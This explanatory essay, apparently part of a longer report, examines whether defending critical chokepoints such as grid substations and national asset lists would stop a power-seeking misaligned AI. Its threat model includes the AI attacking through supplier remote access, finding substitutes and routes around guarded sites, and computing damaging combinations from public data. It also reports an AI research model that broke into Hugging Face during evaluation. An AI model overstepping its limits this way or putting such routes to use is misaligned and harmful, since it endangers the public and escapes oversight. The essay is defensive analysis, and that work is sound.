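# Defending chokepoints and critical functions instead of every system

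## Why defenders choose a few assets to protect, and what the choice assumes

Critical infrastructure protection means identifying the systems and assets a society most needs and defending those first. A government considers infrastructure critical if it judges that losing it would seriously harm security, the economy or public health. Examples include power stations, waterworks and payment networks. Companies make the same kind of choice among their own computers and data. Nobody has the money or staff to secure every computer, building and supplier, so officials and managers designate certain assets, firms or functions as critical. This designation usually brings extra duties or extra help.

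The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, traces the idea of singling out a few vital assets to British and American military theorists between the world wars. They speculated that long-range bombing of industry might win a war with relatively few resources. In the Second World War, Allied planners looked for the few plants whose loss would cripple the Axis economy. They had persistent trouble finding them, and even raids that hit their targets often achieved less than the planners hoped, because the economy as a whole absorbed the damage. Defenders who list vital assets today face the same problem of identifying which losses would cripple the whole system.

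Most defenders have had criminals, terrorists and hostile states in mind. The eight cases below are about whether the same strategy would stop a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. If such a system sought power, it would need a route to power, which is a sequence of steps that gives an actor irreversible control over people, institutions or resources. The worry is that it would find an unguarded route, one that avoids all the assets and functions defenders chose to protect.

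The cases do not depend on how likely an AI is to try this, and existing estimates don't isolate that likelihood. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts, who on average gave "dangerous capabilities" in AI a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. That category includes human misuse and accidents as well as misalignment.

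### The coverage problem

A defender must watch every way in, because an attacker needs only one. *Weakest Link*, from the network security handbook *Building Internet Firewalls*, gives the traditional advice that defenders should spread their attention evenly and leave no part much weaker than the rest, since attackers will look for the weakest point and concentrate there. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) describes the imbalance between attacker and defender as an "OR-of-ANDs". The attacker must complete every step along a path (the ANDs), but any one path will do (the OR).

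In 1998 President Clinton gave federal agencies five years to eliminate any significant vulnerability of critical infrastructure to physical or cyber attack. The Congressional Research Service notes that the systems were so large and complex that officials had to manage the risk instead.

AI agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, have since made it cheap to try breaking into a large number of systems. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes a hacker who broke into the websites of more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, while doing almost none of the work. According to Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, the agents tried over 1,200 sites. The hacker spent about $5,000 on AI, or roughly $50 for each successful breach and a little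 over $4 for each site tried. These figures cover only the cost of breaking in, and we can infer little from them about the damage, because Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took.

Another group of agents worked even faster. *AI Agents Breached 11 Organizations in 26 Seconds* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they compromised 395 organisations by exploiting flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. An agent can also break in without a criminal directing it. CTech reports that the agent that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 was an OpenAI research model under evaluation.

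Attackers have had to choose between hitting many victims crudely and studying one closely. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that agents may remove this trade-off. In every network it enters, an agent can read documents and system settings, work out which assets are valuable, and tailor its next move to that victim.

Defenders also have AI, but whether that restores the balance depends on speed. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models this mathematically. In its model, each weakness draws attackers, who draw more attackers, until someone patches it. The expected total number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both the discovery and the patching of weaknesses. A defender who uses AI to find weaknesses faster but still patches at the old pace can fail to meet this condition.

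Splunk's *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security* points out that breaking in is only the first stage of an attack and that defenders can still detect the intruder at every later stage. Splunk sells detection software, but the point is sound. If an intruder has to pass through particular later stages, defenders can concentrate on those stages instead of trying to watch every entry point.

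### Spreading a budget or concentrating it

Suppose a defender has 1,000 systems and 1,000 units of money to protect them. Each attempt to break into a system with one unit spent on it has a 1% chance of succeeding, and doubling the spending halves that chance. If the defender spreads the money evenly, an attacker who tries every system once has a 1 − 0.99^1000 chance, or about 99.996%, of getting into at least one.

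Now suppose that what the attacker really wants lies behind ten of those systems, so that every attack must take one of the ten. The defender can leave the money where it is or move all of it to the ten, at 100 units each. The attacker's chance of success is then:

| Attempts on each of the ten systems | Budget spread over all 1,000 | Budget spent on the ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 63% | 1% |
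| 100 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

Protecting a few assets becomes more appealing as attempts get cheaper, and it still helps if extra spending reduces risk less than assumed. If a hundredfold increase in spending cuts the risk only tenfold, a single round of attempts succeeds about 1% of the time, which is still far below 9.6%. A more serious worry is that these calculations treat each attempt as independent. In the PaperCut intrusions, a flaw in one shared program exposed hundreds of organisations together. Ten guarded systems that all run the same faulty program are likewise closer to one system than to ten independent ones.

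Concentrating protection also assumes that the defender has found every way to the goal. Suppose there may be an eleventh way, through a system that now has no protection, and that an attacker always succeeds if it exists. Against a single round of attempts, concentration beats an even spread only if the chance that such a way exists is below about 9.6%, so the defender has to be about 90% sure of having found them all. Against ten rounds, concentration is better unless that chance exceeds about 65%, because an even spread will probably fail over that many rounds anyway.

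*How do you defend a network?* (Dziubiński and Goyal, 2017) gives a general model of this choice. A defender guards some nodes of a network, and an adversary then removes unguarded ones. Large connected pieces are worth disproportionately more than small ones, so the adversary's best targets are separators, sets of nodes whose removal splits the network. The defender can block a given separator by guarding just one node in it. The best defence is therefore either a minimal set of nodes that blocks the separators worth attacking, or every node. The minimal set is closely related to what engineers call a cut set, a set of assets such that every route to the goal passes through at least one of them.

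Their simplest example complicates the table above. A hub connects three outer nodes, and the value of a connected piece is the square of its size, so the whole network is worth 16. Without the hub, three isolated nodes remain, worth 3 in total. Let guarding a node cost 3.5:

- If an attack costs more than 13 per node, the adversary stays away and the defender guards nothing.
- Between 5 and 13, the defender should guard the hub alone.
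- Between 1 and 5, the defender does best to guard nothing again, because the adversary would strip away most or all of the outer nodes and leave a well-defended hub with little attached to it.
- Below 1, the defender should guard all four nodes.

When attacks take few resources, the case for concentration gets stronger in the table but disappears in the hub example, because the defender values different things in each. In the table, only the goal behind the ten systems matters, so the defender can lose the other 990. In the hub example, the defender also wants to keep the outer nodes. A defender who cares only about preventing a takeover might accept losing them, but a government whose citizens live there can't.

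### A city's water: the function, the plant and the control server

"Critical" applies to several different kinds of thing, and a city's water supply is a convenient way to tell them apart.

A critical function is a service society depends on, such as supplying water, whichever assets provide it. *National Critical Functions*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), counts more than 150,000 public water systems that perform this function. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), from the US Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, describes how CISA breaks supplying water down into systems, such as public water systems, and then into assets, such as treatment plants.

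A chokepoint is an asset or step that an attacker must pass or hold to reach a given goal, because no substitute exists. If a city has only one water treatment plant, that plant is a chokepoint for an attacker who wants to cut off the city's treated water. If the city builds a second plant that can carry the full load, the first is no longer a chokepoint, though water treatment is as critical as before. The attacker's goal also matters, since someone who wants to poison the water might not need the plant if the pipes downstream are open to tampering.

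An organisation's crown jewels are the few systems or data sets it cannot carry out its main task without. The control server that runs the pumps and valves in a utility's plant is one of them if staff cannot operate the equipment by hand for long. Crown jewels are relative to an organisation. Losing one small town's control server would be a disaster for the town's utility but would barely affect the country.

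Network engineers have long built chokepoints on purpose. The "Choke Point" section of *Building Internet Firewalls* gives the example of a firewall that is a site's only connection to the internet, which forces attackers into a narrow channel that the defender can watch. According to the book, relying on a single point is a risk, but defenders can guard that point carefully. The book also calls a chokepoint useless if attackers can go around it, for example through a connection to another company that has its own internet link.

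### Disrupting an asset and controlling it

Officials have written most critical-asset lists with saboteurs in mind, such as someone who wants to cut off a city's water, rather than intruders who might want to control the waterworks. In 2001, Congress defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating impact, and that definition is still law. The federal priority list that GAO examined covers assets that would cause national or regional catastrophe "if destroyed or disrupted". According to the Congressional Research Service, an asset has to pass thresholds for deaths, economic loss, length of mass evacuation or effects on national security to get on that list. A quiet takeover that left the asset running would barely register on most of those measures.

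Policymakers mostly measure what happens when something stops working, but some policies use broader wording. A 2003 presidential directive also mentioned efforts to "exploit" infrastructure, and CISA includes the "corruption" of a function in its definition, which could cover a plant that runs normally under unauthorized control.

An AI that sought power would probably need a lot of working infrastructure, because it runs on computers that need electricity, cooling and spare parts. This changes which defences help. Policy in the United States has leaned towards building in spare capacity so that no single asset matters too much. This works well against a saboteur, who has to stop three treatment plants instead of one, but an intruder who only wants one working plant can pick the weakest.

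Keeping control of a plant is also harder than sabotaging it because the intruder has to stay in its systems, and each day gives the operators another chance to notice and cut the connection. Sabotage can be over in minutes. Splunk's argument about later detection therefore applies more strongly to an intruder who wants lasting control than to a saboteur, at least where the operators are still watching and can still take over.

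### The argument for concentrating, and its four conditions

Applied to a misaligned AI, the case for the strategy runs as follows:

1. To gain lasting power, the AI must follow some route to power.
2. Every such route crosses at least one member of a small set of assets or functions (completeness).
3. Defenders can find the members of that set before the AI does (identification).
4. A guarded member withstands attack, including attack from trusted neighbours and insiders (holding).
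5. The set does not change faster than the defence can follow (stability).
6. So defenders who guard the set keep the AI from power, even if it breaks into everything else.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and any doubts have to be about whether the premises are true.

It is hard to make the guarded set both small and complete. The set of all assets is trivially complete, but guarding it brings back the problem of covering every system. If a small set is complete, displacement, the shift of an attack from a guarded target to an unguarded one, gives the attacker no useful target. A set can be incomplete because it omits assets that seem too minor to guard individually but could cause serious harm if many failed together. CISA officials told GAO that the loss of one large electrical transformer might fall below the threshold for the federal list, while an attacker who exploited a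 common flaw in many transformers at once could do regional or national harm.

Even a defender with a perfect map of the network may protect the wrong assets by choosing the best-connected ones. Dziubiński and Goyal find that the nodes worth guarding are typically not the ones that score highest on the usual measures of how central a node is. Their model also assumes perfect defence, meaning that a guarded node never falls. They call this one of their more substantial assumptions, and no real defender has that advantage. In a real waterworks, the office computers and the pump controls increasingly share networks, so an intruder may reach the pumps through someone's email.

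The choice assumes that the set of critical points is stable, but technology and business change it over time, and protection itself can change it too. *The Three Myths of Firewalls* observes that the more inconvenient a firewall is, the more likely its users are to set up their own back door to work from home, which creates a route the firewall doesn't guard.

Among the cases that follow, electricity substations and the American national lists mainly test identification. Crown jewels, critical software and AI developers mainly test holding, while DNA synthesis and coups mainly test completeness. Handing critical functions over to AI tests both completeness and stability.

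## The power grid: nine substations and the problem of ranking targets

Substations use large transformers to raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission and lower it again near homes and businesses. The United States has about 55,000 transmission substations, and some matter much more than others. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid* (2015), high-voltage transformers make up less than 3% of the country's transformers and carry 60–70% of its electricity. The grid therefore looks like a good place to concentrate protection, if someone can work out which substations to protect.

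### The 2013 analysis

In early 2013 Jon Wellinghoff, then chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), told his staff to find the critical points in the three electrical systems that serve the contiguous United States. These systems, called interconnections, cover the East, the West and Texas. The links between them are limited, so one can supply little power to another in an emergency. FERC's engineers simulated the loss of different combinations of large substations using power-flow software, which calculates how the flow of electricity changes when equipment fails or is disconnected.

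In March 2014, Rebecca Smith of the *Wall Street Journal* made public FERC's finding that losing nine substations on a scorching summer day could black out the country from coast to coast, for weeks if not months. Four of the nine were in the East, three in the West and two in Texas. The newspaper chose not to list the 30 critical substations FERC had studied. Wellinghoff, who had by then left FERC for a law firm, told Smith that probably fewer than 100 substations (under 0.2% of the total) needed protection from physical attack.

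Outsiders can't check the analysis. FERC's *Second Set of Responses of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, written for Senator Lisa Murkowski after an April 2014 hearing, describes two slide presentations, for 20 March and 12 April 2013. The team considered no other analytical approach, and FERC sent the senator its description of the method separately. Among Smith's sources, some federal officials thought the result might overstate the danger, while some experts said that simulations widely used in the industry gave similar answers. The number of substations an attacker would need changes with the weather, demand and which power stations are running.

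The warning that the whole grid would be down for at least 18 months has weaker support. It comes from a June 2013 memo that FERC's director of external affairs wrote to help Wellinghoff simplify the findings, and it assumes that the attackers also destroyed a transformer manufacturer. Large transformers are slow to replace because only a handful of American factories build them, but the 18-month figure did not come from the power-flow model.

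Different sets of nine substations produced similar results, a finding that the headlines left out but that matters most to a defender. Guarding one such set would leave the others open to attack. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of the 30 substations were in each interconnection, and that losing any four in the East, any three in the West or any two in Texas would black out that interconnection. To prevent a blackout in any of them, defenders would have to guard seven substations in the East, eight in the West and nine in Texas, or 24 of the 30. If they wanted only to prevent all three from blacking out together, guarding the seven in the East would be enough, though the West and Texas could still lose power. The real number depends on how many combinations of substations would cause a blackout, but defending against an attack on nine sites can require guarding many more than nine.

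Publishing the number angered FERC. Its acting chairwoman, Cheryl LaFleur, said the article "crosses the line from transparency to irresponsibility", Courthouse News reported, and FERC's lawyers referred the leak to the Department of Energy's inspector general. Later research casts doubt on the assumption behind this secrecy, that attackers could not easily produce the list themselves.

### Metcalf and the standard that followed

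Four days after the second presentation, in the early hours of 16 April 2013, gunmen shot 17 large transformers in 19 minutes at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and fled before the police arrived. The grid operator routed power around the site and avoided a blackout. Police had arrested nobody by March 2014, according to WGBH's *Small-Scale Attacks Could Bring Down U.S. Power Grid, Report Says* (2014).

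The modelling came before the attack, although the public heard about the attack first, but Metcalf made the modelling urgent. Wellinghoff feared that the shooting was a dress rehearsal, and the Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* (2018) calls the attack a turning point. At the time, federal rules required utilities to protect vital substations only at nuclear power plants. In March 2014 FERC gave the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory reliability rules for the grid, 90 days to propose physical security rules. NERC proposed a standard called CIP-014, which FERC approved that November in *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014).

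Under CIP-014, the companies that own the substations decide which ones are critical. They do it in four steps:

1. The owner works out which of its substations the rule covers. All those operating at 500 kilovolts (kV) or more are in. A substation between 200 and 499 kV is in if it connects to at least three others and its lines score more than 3,000 points, at 700 points for each line below 300 kV and 1,300 for each line above. Three 345 kV lines are enough, while four 230 kV lines are not. A few others qualify through their role in operating limits or in supplying nuclear plants.
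2. The owner simulates losing each covered substation. A substation is critical if its loss could cause instability, uncontrolled separation (the grid breaking into pieces that nobody planned) or cascading, in which one failure overloads other equipment and sets off more failures. The owner also identifies the main control centre that operates each critical substation.
3. An outside party with no ties to the owner checks the list. The owner must either follow its recommendations or write down the technical reasons for refusing.
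4. For each critical site, the owner assesses how someone might attack it and draws up a security plan. An outside reviewer checks both, on the same terms.

FERC had proposed that it and other government authorities could add substations to an owner's list or remove them, but it dropped the idea and relied on audits instead. It did successfully challenge the word "widespread" in NERC's draft, which covered substations whose loss could cause "widespread instability". FERC objected that nobody had defined the word and that owners could read it narrowly enough to leave out critical sites.

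The standard also requires owners to keep their assessments confidential, so the public evidence on how few substations qualify is indirect. Jim Robb, NERC's chief executive, told FERC in April 2023 that the first-step criteria cover every 500 kV substation and the overwhelming majority of 345 kV substations. Owners then judge only a subset to be critical. Wellinghoff's guess of fewer than 100 predates the standard, but it gives an idea of the scale.

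The regulators wanted a short list because of cost. Robb said that cameras alone could easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and that utilities had reported spending $10–15 million on substation security. At $10 million a site, protecting 100 substations would cost $1 billion, and protecting all 55,000 would cost $550 billion.

### Moore County and the later reviews

On 3 December 2022, attackers shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, hitting transformer radiators and circuit breakers. Operators also had to shut down five undamaged substations, and about 42,000 customers lost power during a cold spell. The month before, attacks on six substations in Oregon and Washington State caused five power disruptions.

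Officials considered the Metcalf substation critical, but the attack on it caused no outages because the grid could route power around it. In Moore County, an attack on two lesser-known substations cut off the whole county because customers there had no other supply. CIP-014 deals with substations like Metcalf because its criterion is harm to the interconnection. By that criterion, the Moore County attack was a local event, however bad it was for residents.

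Twelve days after the Moore County attack, FERC ordered NERC to study three questions. NERC answered them in April 2023:

- *Should the standard cover more substations?* NERC said no. Its analysis did not suggest that losing any substation outside the existing criteria could cause instability, separation or cascading, and one large utility that had assessed all of its substations agreed. Robb allowed that more data might change this. A security expert quoted by Utility Dive called the recommendation "curious".
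- *Were owners assessing risk properly?* Not always. Auditors found that owners used inconsistent methods, and some could not produce the technical studies that NERC expected. NERC blamed vague wording in the standard.
- *Should every substation have some minimum protection?* NERC said no again, because local risks differ too much and some utilities can bring in spare or mobile equipment quickly. Panellists at a later conference held by FERC and NERC also opposed mandatory minimum rules, according to RTO Insider's *CIP-014*, a page of news summaries.

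Only the second answer led to a new rule. FERC approved a revised version, CIP-014-4, on 10 September 2026. FERC's *Summaries September 2026 Commission Meeting* (2026) says that it gives owners a consistent approach to identifying critical sites. *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026), by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities, describes the changes. The rule now has ten requirements instead of six. Owners must document their method and run dynamic simulations, which follow the grid through the moments after a failure, as well as steady-state ones, which show whether the remaining lines can carry the load once the grid settles. The criteria for coverage have not changed, and substations outside the rule still have no minimum protection.

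The new version takes effect on 1 October 2028, nearly six years after the shooting in Moore County. That pace may be acceptable for substations, which stay in place for decades, but it would be too slow for anything that changes as fast as software.

One of the new requirements affects how owners decide what is critical. Until now, they have generally tested the loss of one substation at a time. Under a 1,500-foot proximity rule, they will also have to consider attackers hitting a neighbouring substation in the same raid. The *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026), from Ontario's grid operator, the IESO, describes this as considering nearby facilities when evaluating physical attacks. The rule is sensible for gunmen on foot, but the attack that FERC modelled in 2013 involved up to four substations in one interconnection, which did not have to be near each other.

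Distance matters even less to an intruder who works through computers. CIP-014 covers physical attack, and NERC has separate standards for cybersecurity. *Trump admin moves to block risky foreign technology from US power grid* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the White House issued an order in August 2026 on risky foreign hardware, software and remote-access services in the grid. If one supplier can log in to equipment at dozens of substations, someone who takes over the supplier's account can reach all of them at once. A misaligned AI would be more likely to attack this way than physically, and a test that removes substations one at a time would not detect the risk.

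### Why ranking assets one by one can fail

A small invented grid shows what such a test misses. Four lines supply 14 units of demand:

- Line A alone serves a town that needs 5 units.
- Line D alone serves a village that needs 1.
- Lines B and C both run to a city that needs 8, and either of them can carry the full 8.

If the lines are ranked by the harm that losing each would do, A comes first, with a loss of 5, and D second, with a loss of 1. B and C tie for last because losing either one does no harm.

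An attacker with one strike does the most damage by hitting A, the line at the top of the list. With two strikes, the attacker does the most damage by hitting B and C, the two lines at the bottom. Losing B and C blacks out the city, a loss of 8 units, while losing A and D would mean a loss of only 6.

The defender's best choice also changes with the number of strikes. The table below assumes that a guarded line never fails and that the attacker sees which lines are guarded before choosing targets.

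| Lines guarded | Worst loss from one strike | Worst loss from two strikes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 (A) | 8 (B and C) |
| A | 1 (D) | 8 (B and C) |
| B | 5 (A) | 6 (A and D) |
| A and D | 0 | 8 (B and C) |
| A and B | 1 (D) | 1 (D) |
| A, B and D | 0 | 0 |

If the defender can guard one line and the attacker can strike two, guarding A leaves a loss of 8, the same as guarding nothing. Guarding B or C reduces the loss to 6. A defender who can guard two lines and follows the ranking will protect A and D, and the city will still lose power. Guarding A and B instead would cut the loss to 1.

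Cut sets explain why a single guard on B is enough to save the city. Every route for getting electricity to the city uses B or C, so B and C together form a cut set, and an attacker has to destroy both. Every way of blacking out the city includes destroying B, so B alone is a cut set for the attack, and so is C. A defender only has to keep one backup working, because an attacker has to break them all. Dziubiński and Goyal's model relies on the same fact.

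To prevent every possible blackout in this grid, the defender must guard line A, line D and either B or C. That is three of the four lines, so the defence is hardly concentrated. The defender can guard fewer lines only if it can accept some losses, such as a blackout in the village on line D.

Alderson, Brown, Carlyle and Cox (2013) make the general point in *Sometimes There Is No "Most-Vital" Arc* ("arc" means a network link). The most damaging pair of links to lose need not include the most damaging single link, and the most damaging set of three need not include the most damaging pair. Which link matters most therefore depends on how many the attacker can take out and what the operators can then do with the rest.

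Planners can avoid ranking altogether by modelling the contest itself. Brown, Carlyle, Salmerón and Wood (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, describe a calculation with three moves. First the defender chooses which assets to protect (*d*). Then the attacker, who can see that choice, picks the worst attack it can afford (*a*). Finally the operators reroute supplies to limit the damage (*r*). If *L* is the loss that results, the defender is looking for

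min over *d*, max over *a*, min over *r*, of *L*(*d*, *a*, *r*).

In the small grid, with one guard and two strikes, the inner two moves give a loss of 8 if the defender guards A or D and 6 if the defender guards B or C, so the defender guards B or C. Brown and colleagues applied models of this family to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the Border Patrol in Yuma, Arizona, and an electricity transmission system.

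An analyst can check every combination in a four-line grid by hand, but a real grid has too many. Nine substations can be chosen from a list of 30 in more than 14 million ways, and from 55,000 in about 10^37 ways. Optimisation methods can search without trying each combination, but analysts are still tempted to draw up a shortlist first and search only within it. If they choose the shortlist by testing substations one at a time, they exclude B and C before the search begins. FERC has not published enough to show whether its list of 30 had this flaw.

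Attackers can do this kind of analysis too. Brown and colleagues drew on many exercises in which teams gathered public data about a real system, built a model of it and looked for the most damaging attack. They concluded that if they could get the data, anyone could. This weakens the case for relying on secrecy and makes it harder to meet the condition that defenders find the assets that matter before an attacker does. An AI that can collect public records and write optimisation code might find the same combinations as the defender's analysts, and might find them sooner if the defender is still working from a ranked list.

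### Where the attack goes next

The table also shows displacement. When no line is guarded, an attacker with two strikes blacks out the city and the defender loses 8 units. If the defender guards B, the attacker strikes A and D instead, and the defender loses 6. The guard saves the city but reduces the loss by only 2 units. A guard is worth the difference in damage between the attacker's best plan and the next best, which may be much less than the value of what it protects.

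How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A saboteur who switches from the city to the town and the village achieves less. But if the attacker must black out at least 5 units to succeed, hitting A alone would be enough, and so would hitting B and C together. Guarding B would then gain the defender nothing. An AI seeking lasting control might be in this position, because a second-best route to control could serve it as well as the best one, so a defence that works well against saboteurs might be worthless against it.

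Two studies from 2007 work out what a defender should do when attackers respond to its choices. Both find that the best plan can leave some sites with no protection.

In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, Powell ranks sites by how much the attacker would gain from attacking them. The defender spends first on the top site until it is no more attractive than the second, then on both until they are level with the third, and so on. Suppose attacks on three sites would be worth 10, 6 and 2 to the attacker, and each unit of spending takes one unit off the value of the site it protects. A defender with a budget of 8 should spend 6 on the first site and 2 on the second, which brings both down to 4. The third site is worth only 2, so the attacker has no reason to attack it, and it should get nothing until the budget passes 12. An even split of the 8 units would leave the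 first site worth more than 7 to the attacker.

In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson drop the assumption that the defender knows what the attacker wants. The attacker still sees the defences before choosing a target, so strengthening one site makes an attack on the others more likely. In this model, the defender may do best to leave a site undefended, and may even turn down extra security that costs nothing. Suppose losing one depot would hurt the defender ten times as much as losing a second, but the attacker may well find them equally tempting. If so, the attacker will choose the second depot as long as it is easier to hit. A free fence around it could send the attacker to the first.

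Two of their other results apply to the grid and beyond. First, a central planner defends better than a collection of local ones, because each local defender ignores the attacks it diverts to its neighbours. CIP-014 leaves the decisions to individual owners, and FERC gave up the power to change their lists, so nobody is clearly responsible for these diverted attacks. Second, as the list of sites grows, a defender can reduce the chance of a successful attack at reasonable cost only if the number of *valuable* targets stays limited. The whole strategy of concentrating protection depends on this condition. If new ways to do serious harm keep appearing, guarding a few of them costs money and does little good.

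Both models also assume that the attacker picks one target, but the hacker's agents in the first section tried website after website. An undefended site doesn't work as a decoy against an attacker like that, because the attacker takes every site that is open. Leaving a site undefended then makes sense only if the defender can bear to lose it.

### Whether real grids have a small vulnerable set

*Small Vulnerable Sets Determine Large Network Cascades in Power Grids* (2017) gives the best evidence that the dangerous parts of a real grid are few. Yang, Nishikawa and Motter simulated cascading failures in the North American grid under many different operating conditions and recorded which components failed as the cascades spread. Across all these conditions combined, the components prone to fail made up a small part of the network and lay near its centre. Large cascades were also far more likely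 to begin with a failure close to these components than with one far away.

That is encouraging for a defender with a limited budget, and it suggests that the short lists produced by FERC and CIP-014 reflect something real about the grid. But the study's vulnerable components are the ones that fail during a cascade, usually because power diverted from elsewhere overloads them, and fences and guards can't prevent an overload. Giving those lines more capacity, or changing how operators run the grid around them, could do more good. The study also deals with failures in general, not with an opponent searching for the worst combination. And even a small part of a network with tens of thousands of components can be a long list.

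Because the vulnerable set is central, a defender might skip the simulation and protect whatever looks central on the map. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) tested that shortcut in *Do Topological Models Provide Good Information about Electricity Infrastructure Vulnerability?* They subjected 40 areas of the eastern US grid and a standard test network to random failures and several kinds of deliberate attack, then measured the damage in three ways. Two measures used only a topological model, which treats the grid as points joined by lines and ignores how electricity flows. These were the average length of the paths between points and the number of connections to generators that the network had lost. The third was the size of the blackout in a simulation of cascading failure.

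Deliberate attacks did more damage than random failures on all three measures, but which kind of attack was worst depended on the measure. In individual simulations, the map-based scores were only mildly correlated with the size of the blackout, so a defender who chose sites from the map would often protect the wrong ones.

The mismatch arises because electricity, unlike a parcel, takes every available path at once, with more of it flowing where it meets less resistance. When a line fails, its load shifts immediately to all the other lines, and the next one to overload may be far away. A map of connections shows none of this. A 2009 study by Wang and Rong, based on such a map, even concluded that under some assumptions, attacking the least loaded points of the US grid would do more harm than attacking the most heavily loaded ones.

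The two studies are compatible. Yang and colleagues found the vulnerable components by simulating power flows, and only then saw that they were central. Many other components may be just as central without being vulnerable. Together, the studies suggest that a grid can have a fairly small set of places that matter most, and that finding them requires simulating the grid under stress across many conditions and combinations of losses.

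Grid engineers can build such a model because they know the equations that govern the flows, have records of the equipment, and agree on what a blackout is. Even so, NERC's auditors found in 2023 that some owners had not done the required studies properly, nine years after FERC made them mandatory. A defender trying to find the assets that a misaligned AI would need has no equations for how power over institutions flows and no agreed measure of the loss. Ranking those assets one by one is much easier than building and testing a model of their combinations, so officials will probably start with a ranked list.

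## The United States: from a database of 77,069 assets to 55 critical functions

Officials who want to list everything vital to a country, from dams to payment firms, have no equivalent of the grid engineers' simulations. American officials have tried listing assets, then functions, then companies, and each new kind of list was supposed to include something the previous kind had left out. Allied planners in the Second World War faced the same problem from the attacker's side.

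### Ball bearings and substitutes

In 1943, American planners thought ball bearings were a chokepoint in the German war economy. Aircraft, tanks and guns all needed them, and about half of Germany's output came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. Bombers badly damaged the plants on 17 August, and by September production there had fallen to 35% of its earlier level. A second raid on 14 October also did heavy damage, but the attackers lost 62 of their 228 bombers. They could not sustain such losses and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

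These figures come from the *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the official American inquiry into the bombing's effects. Its investigators examined the industry's records and found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production. German manufacturers had stocks to draw on, and their machine tools survived better than the buildings. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing where they could, and the government dispersed the industry. By the autumn of 1944, output had returned to its pre-raid level.

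The planners knew Germany needed bearings, but they underestimated how long it could manage without new ones from Schweinfurt. Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, argued in his memoirs that repeated attacks on all the bearing plants at once would have stopped arms production within about four months. If so, Schweinfurt was not a cut set by itself, though all the plants together may have been.

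A government that lists its own vital assets is usually in Germany's position and benefits from substitutes. Defence against a misaligned AI would reverse the roles. The defenders, like the bombers, would be trying to deny an opponent something it needs, and the opponent would look for stocks, redesigns and other suppliers. Guarding an asset would stop the AI only if it could not find a substitute in time.

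### The National Asset Database

In a February 2003 strategy, the White House told the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to develop a uniform method for identifying nationally critical facilities and to build a database of them. The department listed 160 key assets that year. In 2004 it began asking states and territories for nominations, and by 2006 the National Asset Database contained 77,069 assets.

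According to the Congressional Research Service, the department's inspector general found that the database listed petting zoos and water parks alongside nuclear power plants and dams. He also found no assurance that it included every critical asset.

The database's best-known flaw is that it listed petting zoos, but inconsistent counting may have been worse. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered subway stations one by one. Differences in the two cities' number of entries would therefore mostly have reflected how their officials reported assets.

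A very large database can still be useful if nobody treats it as a list of priorities. DHS and three other agencies maintain a separate collection called Homeland Infrastructure Foundation-Level Data, which includes truck-driving schools and cruise ship terminals. Being listed there gives a site no special status. The agencies collect the data so that planners can look up an ordinary site if a particular emergency makes it critical. DHS discontinued the public version in 2025.

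### The prioritised list

In 2007, Congress required DHS to keep the national database and to draw from it a much shorter classified list of priorities, updated every year. Officials at first judged assets partly by size, such as how many people a building could hold or how much a pipeline carried. After 2009 they judged assets by the consequences of losing them.

By May 2021 the list contained 1,404 assets, less than 2% of the number in the 2006 database. Of these, 88 were in Level 1, the top category, for losses on the scale of Hurricane Katrina or the attacks of 11 September 2001. To qualify, an asset must meet at least two of the list's four thresholds, which cover deaths, economic loss, evacuation and national security.

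When GAO reviewed the shorter list in 2022, nine of the 12 CISA officials and all ten infrastructure stakeholders it interviewed questioned whether the list was relevant or useful. One CISA security adviser had two weeks to check dozens of entries and called the estimates of consequences "a total guess". CISA's headquarters replied that regional staff only had to confirm that the sites were still operating under similar conditions, which does not explain who was checking the estimates.

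The list also hardly changed. States nominated 421 assets between fiscal year 2018 and May 2021, but the list grew by only 38. CISA turned down most of the nominations, often because the paperwork was incomplete or did not show that the predicted deaths would be "prompt". One senior official said the programme no longer found anything significant that the government did not already know about. Officials may have found nearly everything that fitted their criteria, but that doesn't show that the criteria were right.

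Water officials told GAO that, while preparing for a major hurricane in 2017, they found that the list could include a big hospital but omit the water system it depended on, even though the hospital would have to evacuate if the water failed. The water sector generally disregarded the list after that.

The programme allows for some combinations of assets, which a one-by-one ranking like those in the grid case would miss. After hurricanes Gustav and Ike damaged a group of refineries in 2008 and caused a national shortage of some petrochemicals, DHS began recognising clusters, meaning sites that fall below the thresholds individually but pass them together. A cluster qualifies only if a single event could disrupt all of it. GAO found that the criteria allowed for a single cyber incident but not for a prolonged or spreading attack, the kind an intruder with many AI agents would probably carry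 out.

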